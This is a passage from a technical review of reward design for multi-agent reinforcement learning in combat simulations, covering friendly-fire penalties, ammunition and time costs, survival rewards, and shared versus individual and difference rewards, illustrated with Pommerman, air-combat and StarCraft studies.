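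The rule for unfinished battles also matters, because a cautious team might have won some of its draws with more time. In *TABX*, the team with the higher average health wins when time runs out, and the learning team loses if health is equal. The designers added this tie-break because a reward of −1 for losing often made agents avoid combat. Where friendly fire is possible, such a rule also makes a team that has damaged its own units more likely to lose when time runs out.

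A proper test would train agents several times at each of several friendly-fire penalties and report friendly kills alongside wins. The closest comparison, in *UneVEn* (2020), uses two penalties, 0.5 and 1, in StarCraft battles where units cannot shoot their allies. The penalty applies when the enemy damages or kills an allied unit, and at 1 it gives allied and enemy lives equal weight. *UneVEn* describes the higher penalty as making relative overgeneralisation more likely, in which agents settle for a safe action because the alternative earns more reward only if their team-mates cooperate. A friendly-fire penalty could have the same effect, but this comparison doesn't test that.

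### Why agents stop using a dangerous weapon

Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board, and in team mode the agents in opposite corners are allies. Their only weapon is a bomb that explodes ten steps after an agent places it. The flames kill anyone they reach, including the bomb's owner and its ally. Agents also need bombs to clear the wooden walls between them, so an agent that places none usually cannot reach an enemy.

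Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the chance that an agent kills itself if it places a bomb and then moves at random. The agent has nine moves before the explosion, with five options each time (four directions or staying put), so there are 5⁹, or about 1.95 million, possible sequences. They counted how many sequences end in each cell and added up the counts for the cells that the flames would cover. On a typical starting board, the chance of suicide was 0.39, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.38 for the four corners.

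If an agent has a 0.4 chance of dying with each bomb, its chance of surviving b bombs is (0.6)^b. That is about 8% after five bombs and less than 2% after eight, and Gao and colleagues say that an agent may well need eight to reach an enemy. Even after reaching one, it earns no reward for winning until all its opponents are dead.

The risk varies with the board. In the middle of an empty board it is only 0.16, which would leave a 25% chance of surviving eight bombs. The worst case is a long corridor with a powerful bomb at its closed end, where only one of the 1.95 million sequences is safe. All these figures are for random movement, and an agent that knows how to take cover would do far better.

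Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) say in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* that agents commonly settle on placing no bombs. They call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy do not improve it. An agent that occasionally places a bomb without knowing how to escape does worse than one that places none, but it can only learn to escape by placing bombs.

Opponents make the problem worse by blowing themselves up, because a passive agent then wins without doing anything. Discounting may also contribute. The simulator gives −1 for both ties and losses, but Kartal and colleagues train with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. At the start of the game, a tie after 800 steps is therefore worth about −0.45, while a suicide after ten steps is worth −0.99. Doing nothing earns a higher return than an early suicide even if the opponent never makes a mistake.

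These studies are about agents that kill themselves, and none varied the penalty for killing an ally. A heavy friendly-fire penalty could still trap an untrained agent in the same way.

Agents do not always stop using a weapon altogether. In one version of the game in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), agents learned to avoid hurting their opponent. They almost stopped attacking when it was in range but attacked constantly when no one was in range. Any opponent in range was also in view, so agents could tell harmful attacks from harmless ones. This is harder in Pommerman, where the effect of a bomb depends on what everybody does over the next ten steps. By this reasoning, a friendly-fire penalty should be less likely to make agents stop firing altogether if they can see their allies and their shots land quickly.

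### Making early mistakes rarer or cheaper

One remedy is to show the agent how to survive. Kartal and colleagues trained agents on a smaller, 8 × 8 board with two players. They ran 24 training processes at once, all updating one shared network. In one process, a tree search chose the moves by playing out possible futures in the simulator, and the network also learned to imitate those moves. The guided agents learned faster than unguided ones against both an opponent that never moved and a rule-based one, and ended up with better policies against the rule-based one.

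The search was safe but often failed to win when it played alone. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) reports 88 wins, 4 suicides and 108 ties in 200 games against the motionless opponent. Unguided learning did better against the same opponent, so learning does not always collapse on a small board. Doubling the search per move did not help the learning agents and could hurt them. Kartal and colleagues suspect that the slower search produced too few moves to imitate.

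Gao and colleagues instead removed deadly moves from the agent's options. For each possible move, their program checks whether the agent would still have enough time to reach safety before the bombs explode, and deletes the move if not. They tested this on the full board against opponents that never moved. Agents without the program had won no games after five days and about 400,000 games, while agents with it learned the task.

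The agents with safe moves then played the game's standard rule-based opponents, which they had not met in training. In team mode they won 69, 65 and 76 games in three 100-game trials. In the free-for-all mode they won about 42% of games, whereas an agent only as strong as its opponents would win about 25%.

This program protects only the agent that is about to move. To discourage agents from killing allies, Gao and colleagues relied on the reward, subtracting 0.5 for killing a team-mate and adding 0.5 for killing an opponent. They do not report how often agents killed their team-mates. The program could in principle use the same calculation to rule out placing bombs that leave an ally no way out, though this would require assumptions about where the ally will go.

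Another approach is to phase the penalty in as the agent improves. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, combine an exploration reward e with a game reward R:

r = α × e + (1 − α) × R, where α = 1 − tanh(1.2x).

Here x is the average number of enemies that die per game, between 0 and 2. The exploration reward gives 0.005 for placing a bomb and 0.1 for picking up an item. The game reward gives 1 for each dead enemy and subtracts 1 for the agent's own death or a tie. As x rises, the weights change as follows:

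| Average enemy deaths per game | Reward for placing a bomb | Penalty for own death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0023 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

An agent that cannot yet kill anyone loses nothing by blowing itself up. The penalty also shrinks again if the agent starts to struggle. This happened when Huynh and colleagues replaced the motionless opponents with moving ones, and the agent went back to exploring until it learned to catch them. They also trained an agent whose exploration reward decreased linearly on a fixed schedule. It beat the motionless opponents about as quickly, after roughly 5 million steps, but never beat the moving ones. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned schedule might have worked.

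After further self-play training, the agent won 98.85% of its games against the standard opponent. The self-play stage used only the game reward, so the phased reward explains only part of this result. The agent still lost most of its games against opponents that used tree search or communicated with their team-mates.

The schedule does not change the relative weight of killing an enemy and dying, which stays at one to one because both belong to the game reward. A phased friendly-fire penalty could change the relative weights themselves. In the earlier example with a kill reward of 1 and a shot cost of 0.01, the untrained agent hits enemies and allies with 2% of its shots each, so firing is worthwhile only if the friendly-fire penalty is below 0.5. Once it kills an enemy with half its shots and still hits allies with 2%, firing is worthwhile at any penalty below 24.5. A designer could therefore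 start with a low penalty and raise it as the agent's aim improves. However, the agent might first learn to shoot past its allies and then have to unlearn the habit. Huynh and colleagues' experiments do not test this, since their reward has no term for killing a team-mate. The ally loses 1 for dying, and the agent that placed the bomb loses nothing directly.

### Blocking the shot

A simulator could also block shots when an ally is in the line of fire. No published study appears to have compared blocking with a penalty in a combat simulation, but *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020) compares the two in a multiplayer snake game. It reports that, early in training, agents made about ten forbidden moves on average, and that these were their main cause of death. After 10 million steps of training, agents that could not choose such moves survived for more than 350 steps, compared with a little over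 250 for agents without help. They also outlasted agents that could make the moves but were penalized for them.

Blocking shots that would hit allies would let an agent practise aiming safely from the start. However, the agent would never experience the consequences of a bad shot, so it might fire recklessly if someone later removed the block. The kill reward would still give it a reason to move to a position with a clear shot, because a blocked shot kills nobody.

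Some designers make friendly fire harmless instead. Despite its title, HH's code change *update reward func & add friendly fire* removes friendly fire from a dodgeball game for the Unity game engine. It labels each thrown ball with the thrower's team, and hits on that team do not count.

Liu and colleagues and Sun and Tan list no term for friendly fire in their rewards, and neither do most of the papers compared earlier. In their two-dimensional system, Selmonaj and colleagues penalize friendly fire when they train the policies under the commander, but not when they train the commander itself. In their three-dimensional follow-up, they let the control policies observe only their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, because observing more aircraft might make precise control harder to learn. A friendly-fire penalty could not teach such a policy to hold fire when an ally is in the way, because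 its observations don't include allies.

In the 2026 laser tag system of Li and Zhao, one to three robots hunt a single enemy. Besides the penalties of 10 for collisions and for an ally in the shooting zone, a robot's reward at each step has two terms:

- −λ₀ × |d − d*|, where d is the distance to the enemy and d* the desired shooting distance
- −λ₁ × |θ − θₑ|, where θ is the direction of the laser and θₑ the direction of the enemy

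A fixed rule fires the laser when the enemy is close to the centre of the camera image and within about 3 metres, so the agent cannot respond to the ally penalty by not shooting. It could try to avoid the enemy, but then it would lose reward for distance and aim at every step. Li and Zhao do not publish λ₀ and λ₁, so nobody can work out how much good aim makes up for one ally in the shooting zone.

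The firing rule, as Li and Zhao describe it, does not check for allies. The robots rely on steering to keep allies out of the line of fire, and Li and Zhao do not report how often the laser hit one. The nearest evidence comes from collisions with obstacles, which also carry a penalty of 10. The policy trained on this reward still collided in 10% of trials. For the camera-equipped robots, Li and Zhao trained a second policy to imitate the first from images, and it collided in 36% of trials. The imitation training measures only how far the robot's movements differ from the first policy's, so an error that points the laser at an ally counts no more than a harmless error of the same size.

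## What happens when ammunition, time and survival carry a price?

Designers penalize the use of ammunition and time so that agents will win efficiently, but these penalties can fail to help and may even reduce wins. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, tested this at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. Two learning fighters fought one scripted opponent that patrolled a section of airspace. Each aircraft carried four medium-range missiles, and the team that scored the first hit won.

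These agents used if-then rules, such as turning around when they detected an incoming missile, rather than neural networks. Each agent had its own stock of rules, and every rule had a score. Before a fight, the program assembled a script from this stock, favouring rules with higher scores. After the fight, the reward raised or lowered the scores of the rules that had contributed.

### Three rewards for the same fight

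The simplest reward gave 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Another mixed the result with efficiency, so that the result made up three quarters of the reward, the time taken one eighth and the use of missiles one eighth. The last reward ignored whether a missile hit and paid for its probability of a kill, P, which fell with the distance it had flown:

P = (80 − distance in km) / 80.

The nth missile to reach its target earned

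rₙ = Pₙ × (1 − r₁ − r₂ − … − rₙ₋₁),

where the subtracted rewards include those for the opponent's missiles. If the first missile has a kill probability of 0.1, it earns 0.1. A second missile with a probability of 0.8 then earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves 0.18 for all later ones. For training with this reward, Toubman and colleagues made the missiles harmless, so the fight continued after a hit.

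Each missile multiplies the remaining reward by 1 − P, its chance of failing. So rₙ is the probability that all earlier missiles would have failed and this one would have succeeded. The sum of rₙ over a team's missiles is the team's chance of scoring the first hit. The probability reward is therefore a win-or-lose reward averaged over the missiles' possible hits and misses.

A missile that flies 32 km has a 60% chance of a kill, and one that flies 40 km has a 50% chance. Because luck affects each outcome, with a win-or-lose reward it takes about 200 fights with each kind of shot before the difference in average reward reaches twice its standard error. The probability reward shows the difference after one shot of each kind.

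Toubman and colleagues did 150 training runs for each combination of reward and opponent tactic. Each run lasted 100 fights, or 300 against the two tactics that took longer to learn. *Calculated Moves*, Toubman's doctoral thesis (2020), reports another comparison, with runs of 100 or 150 fights and a kill probability that stays at 1 for the first 50 km.

| Opponent's tactic | 2015: gain from probability reward over win-or-lose | 2015: gain over the mix | Thesis: fights won with win-or-lose | Thesis: fights won with the mix | Thesis: fights won with probability reward |
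|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Evades missiles | 15.0% | 18.1% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Fires from close range | 12.4% | 19.4% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Picks a new tactic after each loss | 11.0% | 15.1% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |

The probability reward did best in every comparison, with gains of 10 to 19.4% in the 2015 experiment. The mixed reward did worse than the plain win-or-lose reward against three of the four tactics in 2015 and two of the four in the thesis. Averaged over all tactics in the thesis, agents trained with the mixed reward won 62.5% of fights and those trained with the win-or-lose reward won 63.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evidence that the mixed reward did harm is therefore weak, but it clearly did not help.

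The success of the probability reward may not be due to the reward alone, because agents trained on it also had harmless missiles. Their fights continued after the first hit, so they got feedback on more shots per fight. Separating the two effects would require training agents with harmless missiles and a win-or-lose reward for the first simulated hit.

This kind of reward also needs a simulator that can calculate the probability of a kill. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified and that all three rewards favour optimal behaviour over the realistic behaviour that pilot training needs.

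### Why the mix did not help

The thesis gives the formulas for the mix. A team starts with eight missiles and fires m of them, and the fight lasts for a time t out of a maximum T. After a win, the team earns

3/4 + 1/8 × max(0, 1 − m/7) + 1/8 × (1 − t/T),

and after a loss it earns

1/8 × m/8 + 1/8 × t/T.

A losing team gets credit for the missiles it fired. Toubman chose this deliberately, because a team that fires often has created opportunities, one of which will eventually succeed. A loss after many shots is therefore better than a loss after none. The time term also reverses between wins and losses, rewarding quick wins and slow losses. The 2015 paper describes this term only as the time taken divided by the time allowed, which, read literally, would also reward slow wins.

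An algorithm that maximised this reward would sometimes have a reason to waste missiles. Each extra missile fired lowers a winning team's reward by 1/56 but raises a losing team's reward by 1/64. Firing a missile that has no effect on the result therefore raises the expected reward whenever the team's chance of winning is below about 47%. The agents started with around a 30% chance of winning against the evading opponent.

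In the thesis, however, the credit for losers had no effect on learning. The program changed the score of each contributing rule by

max(100 × (r − 0.5), −25),

where r is the reward. A losing team earns at most 0.25, which gives −25, and the lower limit turns every smaller reward into −25 as well. Toubman had added the credit so that agents could learn from lost fights, but the program treated all losses alike.

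The efficiency terms still affected how much a win raised the scores. Under the win-or-lose reward, every win raised them by 50. Under the mix, a win halfway through the allowed time with four missiles raised them by only about 37. Toubman attributes the mix's poor performance to the two extra terms and adds that other weights might do better. Part of the reason may be that the mix responded less to wins without distinguishing more finely between losses. The 2015 experiment probably used the same update rule as the thesis, which cites a 2014 paper for it.

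Toubman also discusses a formula by Yao and colleagues that accounts for ammunition and survival differently. It gives the result a weight of 0.7, the share of time an aircraft spends without a radar or missile tracking it 0.2, and the share of its missiles that hit 0.1. Toubman objects that the missile term gives nothing for a good shot that misses by chance. The safety term can also be misleading in a team, because one aircraft may have to accept danger for a while so that another can shoot.

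### An ammunition term that grows with use

The two-dimensional air-combat reward of Selmonaj and colleagues has an ammunition term that, as printed, grows as the agent fires, although its purpose is to encourage efficiency. The full kill reward is

kill reward = angle term + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max.

Here c_max is the starting ammunition and c_rem is the ammunition left at the time of the kill. For the more agile aircraft, a kill with 5 of its 205 rounds left earns 0.98 more than a kill with all 205 left, a difference almost as large as the lowest kill reward of 1.

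*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference version, prints the same formula, so if it is a misprint, it appears in both versions. Both give the range of the kill reward as 1 to 2. If the angle term runs from 0 to 1, as the angles in the agents' observations do, the printed sum could range from 0 to 2. Reversing the fraction to c_rem/c_max would reward saving ammunition, but would not produce the stated range either.

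The documentation for the public code, *hhmarl 2D* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), explains how to scale rewards and share them between agents. It omits the kill formula, so it doesn't show whether the agents were trained on the printed version.

If they did, they had little reason to delay a kill to burn ammunition. Firing one more round adds about 0.005 to the reward for a kill, whereas waiting one step reduces that reward by 5% at their discount factor of γ = 0.95, or by at least 0.05 for a reward of 1 or more. But they had a reason to keep firing on the way to the target. A hundred wasted rounds would add 0.49 to the reward for the next kill, and nothing else in the reward penalizes a shot that hits nobody. Counting the rounds fired per kill would show whether this happened, but the event counts that Selmonaj and colleagues publish for this reward cover kills, deaths and friendly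 kills, not rounds.

### When every shot has a fixed price

The three-dimensional follow-up by Selmonaj and colleagues replaces the fraction with a fixed penalty of 0.1 per shot for all three control policies.

With a penalty of 0.1 per shot and a reward of 1 to 10 per kill, a shot breaks even when its chance of a kill is between 1% and 10%, depending on the reward. An enemy inside the cannon's zone has an 80% chance of dying at each step, so the penalty should discourage only shots fired when no enemy is in the zone. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so if every step of firing counts as a shot, one second of such firing brings a penalty of 10, equal to the maximum reward for a kill.

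A fixed penalty for using ammunition works only if the agent can tell good shots from bad ones. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the shooting game Doom from the screen image. Their early agents fired at will, even with no enemy in the line of fire. A small ammunition penalty didn't change this, and a large one stopped the agents from firing at all.

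Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents could not detect enemies accurately, which fits the break-even rule. Suppose an agent cannot tell where the enemies are, so each shot has a 3% chance of a kill. Every shot is then worthwhile if the penalty is below 3% of the kill reward, and none is if the penalty is higher, so no penalty could teach this agent to fire selectively. A large penalty could also leave it stuck never firing, like the Pommerman agents that stop placing bombs.

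Lample and Chaplot solved the problem by improving the agent's perception. During training, the network also had to predict whether an enemy was on the screen, and within a few hours it was right 90% of the time. The agent performed better in every scenario they tried. The reward still included a penalty for shooting, and the final agent beat both the game's built-in bots and average human players.

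### Firing everything at once

An agent that pays nothing for missiles may have a reason to launch them all together. Suppose it carries six missiles, each with an independent 50% chance of destroying the target, and a kill is worth 1. The nth missile in a salvo matters only if all the others miss, so it adds 0.5ⁿ to the expected reward. The penalty per missile then determines the best salvo:

| Penalty per missile | Missiles worth firing at once |
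|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

These figures are for an agent that has no later use for its missiles and cannot wait to see whether the first one hits. With more targets or more time, a saved missile has value, so smaller salvos become attractive even without a penalty. Discounting favors larger salvos because it makes a kill now worth more than a kill later.

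The probability reward of Toubman and colleagues also doesn't penalise the use of ammunition. A team that fires all eight missiles from so far away that each has a 20% chance of a kill earns 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83, if no enemy missile arrives first. A team that waits until it is close enough for an 80% chance and fires once earns 0.80. The reward is therefore slightly higher for firing all eight missiles from long range, even though Toubman says it is preferable to use as few as possible. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many missiles the trained agents fired, so it is unclear whether any of them used this tactic.

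In the simulator by Sun and Tan, the agent decides only when to fire, and the program chooses the target and the weapon. Repeated commands could therefore send several missiles at the same aircraft. The optional penalty for duplicate launches suggests that Sun and Tan anticipated this. The Doom agents that fired constantly are a documented example of wasteful shooting, but they fired constantly because they could not see their targets, and they were not using missiles.

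### Passive play in a strategy game

Penalties for actions and losses can also stop agents from competing at all. In *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project, Wang and Soatto trained agents to play a simplified version of Hedgemony, a wargame from the US research organisation RAND. Two players with different roles allocate defence resources over 20 turns, acting simultaneously. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, then played against saved earlier versions of the other side.

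Later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations when the reward was based on the game's own scoring rules. Wang and Soatto then tried a loss-averse reward, which penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and another that penalised actions. Both led to passive play, and many games ran out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

Loss aversion can make running out the clock the better choice. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −2 and a timeout 0. A player then benefits from forcing a decision only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Two equal players each expect −0.5 from a decisive game, so both do better if time runs out. A penalty for acting has a similar effect when wins and losses otherwise cancel out, since both players score higher by doing nothing.

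Mutual passivity lasts only if a passive player is hard to beat. If one side could defeat an idle opponent nine times out of ten, it would attack even under the loss-averse reward. Wang and Soatto point out that Hedgemony already rewards caution and preparation, so their extra terms may have duplicated that incentive.

This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Wang and Soatto do not publish the added penalties, and neither variant became stable enough for them to compare playing styles as planned. Training was also fragile under the original reward. In one configuration the agents improved, collapsed and partly recovered. A later configuration became stable only after Wang and Soatto limited how far a policy could drift from a saved version. Unstable training may therefore explain some of the failure under the modified rewards. Their advice to track the timeout rate alongside the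 score is useful either way, because passive play can go unnoticed when only the score is tracked.

### When dying costs less than waiting

Designers often discourage passivity with a small penalty at every step. The danger is that death ends the penalties. Write s for the penalty per step and D for the penalty for dying, and take an agent that can earn nothing more and will eventually be shot down. If it dies now, its return is −D. If it dies n steps later, its return is

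−s × (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) − γⁿ × D.

Comparing the two shows that an early death is better whenever

s / (1 − γ) > D.

The left side is the discounted sum of the step penalty applied forever. The number of steps cancels, so the same threshold applies whether the agent could hold out for ten steps or a thousand.

The default weights in Battle, a game in the MAgent2 simulation library, are on the wrong side of this threshold for a typical discount factor. Farama, the organisation that maintains the library, lists a penalty of 0.005 per step and 0.1 for dying, so before discounting, 20 steps carry the same penalty as a death. A game can last 1,000 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted step penalties can add up to about 0.5, five times the penalty for dying.

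An agent that fights well still has an incentive to stay alive. Each attack subtracts 0.1 from its reward and hitting an opponent adds 0.2, so a hit yields a net 0.1, which offsets the penalty for 20 steps. The incentive to die is strongest for a beginner, which rarely hits anyone and also loses 0.1 for each failed attack. The reward weights alone cannot show whether agents learn to seek death, because a beginner might learn to hit opponents first.

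Other rewards give agents less reason to die early. With the same discount factor, Greco's time penalty of 0.08 per step adds up to at most 8, far below the penalty of 250 for being destroyed. In Abmarl's game, the step penalty adds up to 1, exactly equal to the death penalty. Toubman's mix avoids the problem differently, because a losing team receives more reward the longer it lasts.

### Paying aircraft to keep their distance

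Rewards for survival can go wrong in a similar way. Selmonaj and colleagues trained an escape policy, whose only purpose is to stay alive, in their two-dimensional simulator. The basic reward consists only of the fight policy's penalties, including −2 for being destroyed. They compared it with two rewards that also pay at every step:

| Added reward | +0.1 per step | −0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
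| Distance | More than 13 km from opponents | Less than 6 km from opponents |
| Distance and speed | More than 13 km away and faster than 600 knots | Less than 6 km away and slower than 300 knots |

All three policies trained against scripted opponents in battles of up to 300 steps. The agents trained with penalties alone survived longest. Those with added rewards survived for slightly less time in training and were defeated more often in the evaluation, especially the agents whose reward included speed. In recordings, the faster agents left the arena more often. The paper reports these results only in charts and mentions no repeat runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

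Selmonaj and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the step rewards. An agent that stays far enough away for 20 steps earns 2, which offsets the penalty for being destroyed. Over a whole battle it could earn 30, enough to offset 15 such penalties. Its total can therefore stay positive even if it is destroyed, and they argue that this makes the penalty matter less in training.

But a positive total does not by itself make death attractive. An agent that dies loses its future step rewards as well as the 2 points, so an agent at a safe distance loses more by dying under the distance reward than under penalties alone. The explanation is stronger as a claim about learning, because when distance makes returns vary widely, the effect of a rare death may be harder for the algorithm to detect.

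The penalty for being close may be a more direct cause. Selmonaj and colleagues trained with γ = 0.95, so a continuing penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1/0.05 = 2 after discounting, which equals the penalty for dying. Consider an aircraft with an enemy less than 6 km behind it that will eventually shoot it down. Under the distance reward, its return is −2 whether it dies now or 50 steps later. Under penalties alone, dying 50 steps later counts for only about −0.15, so each extra step of survival improves the return. The distance reward therefore removes the incentive to delay death when an escape policy needs it most. Agents that can still get away keep a strong reason to do so, which may be why the overall difference was small.

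The experiment also tested rather large step rewards. In the 2023 version, Selmonaj and colleagues gave only 0.01 per step for the same distances and listed no penalty for being destroyed. With that reward and the later penalty of 2, an agent would have needed 200 steps at a safe distance to offset one death, and the penalties for being close would have totaled only 0.2. Their comparison does not show whether such a small distance reward would have done any harm.

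Another simulation had a similar balance between survival and a steady reward. Toubman describes a dogfighting reward by Leuenberger and Wiering that gives up to 0.1 per step for altitude, to keep the aircraft in the air, and subtracts 25 if the opponent destroys it. At maximum altitude, an agent offsets that penalty in 250 steps. It also gets 5 for each bullet that hits, and five hits destroy the opponent, so 250 steps at maximum altitude earn as much as a kill.

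In their three-dimensional work, Selmonaj and colleagues changed the defend policy's distance reward. At each step, the policy now receives the change in its distance from the enemy, divided by the size of the map. An aircraft that increases the distance by a third of the map's size earns about 0.33 in total before discounting, however long it takes, and then earns nothing for staying there. If it flies back towards the enemy, it loses what it gained. Waiting at a safe distance therefore cannot offset the penalty of 5 for being destroyed.

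## Should team members share reward or earn it separately?

In a team battle, designers can reward each agent only for its own achievements (individual reward) or give every member the same reward, regardless of who earned it (common reward).

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, face one enemy, and a kill earns a reward of 1. A can shoot now with a 40% chance of a kill, but the enemy escapes if A misses. Or A can drive the enemy towards B, which then has an 80% chance. In another battle, B is already in position and has the same 80% chance without A's help.

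| What A does | Individual reward for A | Individual reward for B | Common reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Drives the enemy towards B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing, with B already in position | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With individual reward, agent A takes the poor shot and halves the team's chance of a kill. Shared reward fixes this, but it gives agent A just as much reward for doing nothing in the other battle.

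Common reward is also noisier. If an agent is rewarded only for its own kills, it takes about 200 battles with each tactic to tell a tactic with a 50% chance of a kill from one with a 40% chance. If it is also rewarded for the kills of four team-mates, who each have a 50% chance of one, it takes about 1,000.

When team members share a reward, some agents stop contributing, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the lazy agent problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how this can start. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's random experiments mostly interfere with it and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns not to take part.

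Air combat offers some evidence against individual reward. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* reports that agents rewarded for their own angular advantage, or for closing in on an opponent, pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. These were preliminary tests without a controlled comparison. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) builds a similar conflict into a game where a team fights a powerful boss. Individual rewards favour high-damage skills such as Fireball, but the team cannot win unless somebody draws the boss's attacks and somebody heals.

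Outside combat, *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found the opposite problem. Drones with individual reward learned faster, and drones with shared reward failed to learn at all on large maps.

### Half of a partner's reward

Selmonaj and colleagues tested partial sharing in their two-dimensional air-combat simulator. Each agent received its own reward plus half of its allies' rewards:

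shared reward for agent i = Rᵢ + 0.5 × (sum of the allies' rewards).

Each agent again had one ally, of the other aircraft type. No reward was clearly better in the training curves, but in the evaluation the shared reward performed worse than both the individual reward and the version that also penalises the victim of friendly fire.

With individual reward, both aircraft types averaged a reward of about 1 in training. With shared reward, the more agile type earned more and the slower type earned less. Selmonaj and colleagues see this gap as a sign of the credit assignment problem. The slower aircraft is rewarded for its stronger partner's kills regardless of what it does, so the reward is a poor signal about its own actions. The researchers suspect it may have become a lazy agent, and conclude that agents should earn reward only for their own combat results.

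The shared reward may also favour hanging back. Suppose the slower aircraft could take a kill, worth 1.5, that its partner would otherwise make. With individual reward, it gains 1.5 and should accept up to a 75% risk of being destroyed, which carries a penalty of 2. With sharing, it would get 0.75 from its partner's kill anyway, so taking the kill itself gains it only 0.75 more, and the acceptable risk falls to 37.5%.

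The evidence that agents became idle is indirect. Selmonaj and colleagues publish no counts of kills or deaths under the shared reward, and they do not say whether the training curves include the shared half. If the curves do include it, both would rise from 1 to 1.5 without any change in behaviour, so the agile aircraft may not have fought better. The slower aircraft's decline would then be worse than it looks, because its total would include half of its partner's reward.

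### A win that reinforces suicide

Common reward can also reinforce behaviour that hurts the team. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes a team of two identical neural networks that came second among the learning agents in the 2018 Pommerman competition. The paper gives the example of an agent that kills one opponent and then blows itself up, after which its team-mate kills the other opponent. Both agents receive the reward for winning, so the learning algorithm makes the first agent's actions more likely, including the suicide. Similarly, an agent that camps in a corner while its partner kills both opponents is rewarded for camping.

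Over enough games, the average reward should correct this, since a team that loses a member early wins less often. But Pommerman agents rarely win at first, so a few misleading wins can strongly influence what they learn.

Gao and colleagues added intermediate rewards, but these did not separate the agents' contributions either. Agents received a bonus when an enemy died and a penalty when a team-mate died, no matter who was responsible. The game does not report who placed the bomb. An agent that died before its team won still received 0.5 at the end.

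Gao and colleagues used rules to prevent some behaviour that the reward could not. They removed deadly moves, as in their other Pommerman study, and stopped agents from placing bombs close to a team-mate. They also trained against opponents that never placed bombs, so that the team could not win through an opponent's suicide. The agents won about 70% of games against motionless opponents but never reached 20% against moving ones, and nearly all the remaining games were draws.

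### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A difference reward pays each agent for what it added to the team's result. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. In the version that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe, agent i's difference reward is

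Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

Here R is the team reward, s is the state of the battle and **a** is the list of all agents' actions. The subtracted term keeps the other agents' actions **a**₋ᵢ the same but replaces agent i's action with a default cᵢ, such as holding fire.

Suppose three soldiers face an enemy with 12 points of health. Each shot does 6 points of damage, and the team earns 1 per point of damage plus 10 for a kill. With holding fire as the default, the rewards are:

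| Soldiers firing | Team reward | Difference reward for each soldier firing | Difference reward for each soldier holding fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | (none) |

When two soldiers fire, the third gets nothing here, though it would get 22 under common reward. When all three fire, none of them earns anything, because any two of them would have killed the enemy without the third. Each soldier then has a reason to look for another target.

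Agent i's action does not affect the subtracted term, so an action that raises its difference reward raises the team reward by the same amount. The choice of default action therefore does not change which action is best at that step, though it can make the reward more or less noisy. The main drawback is computing time, because every step needs one extra simulation per agent. The simulator must also be able to replay a step from the same state.

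StarCraft does not allow such replays, so Foerster and colleagues used a learned estimate instead. Their method, COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent), trains a central critic, which is a network that sees the whole battle during training and estimates the team's expected return Q for any combination of actions. The agents do not need the critic once training ends. To judge agent i's action, COMA compares its estimate with the average over everything the agent might have done:

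Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′)),

where πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i's policy chooses action a′. Suppose a soldier fires with probability 0.5, holds fire with probability 0.3 and retreats with probability 0.2, and the critic estimates returns of 20, 10 and 5 for these actions. The average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 14. Firing gets a score of +6, holding fire −4 and retreating −9, so training makes firing more likely. Weighted by their probabilities, the scores add up to zero. Subtracting the average therefore removes noise without changing the direction of learning on average.

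Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles where each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. All agents shared one reward for damage, kills and winning. The table gives the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs per method. The "Separate critics" column shows the better of two versions with critics that use only one agent's observations.

| Team | Separate critics | Central critic without counterfactuals | COMA | Hand-written rule |
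|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
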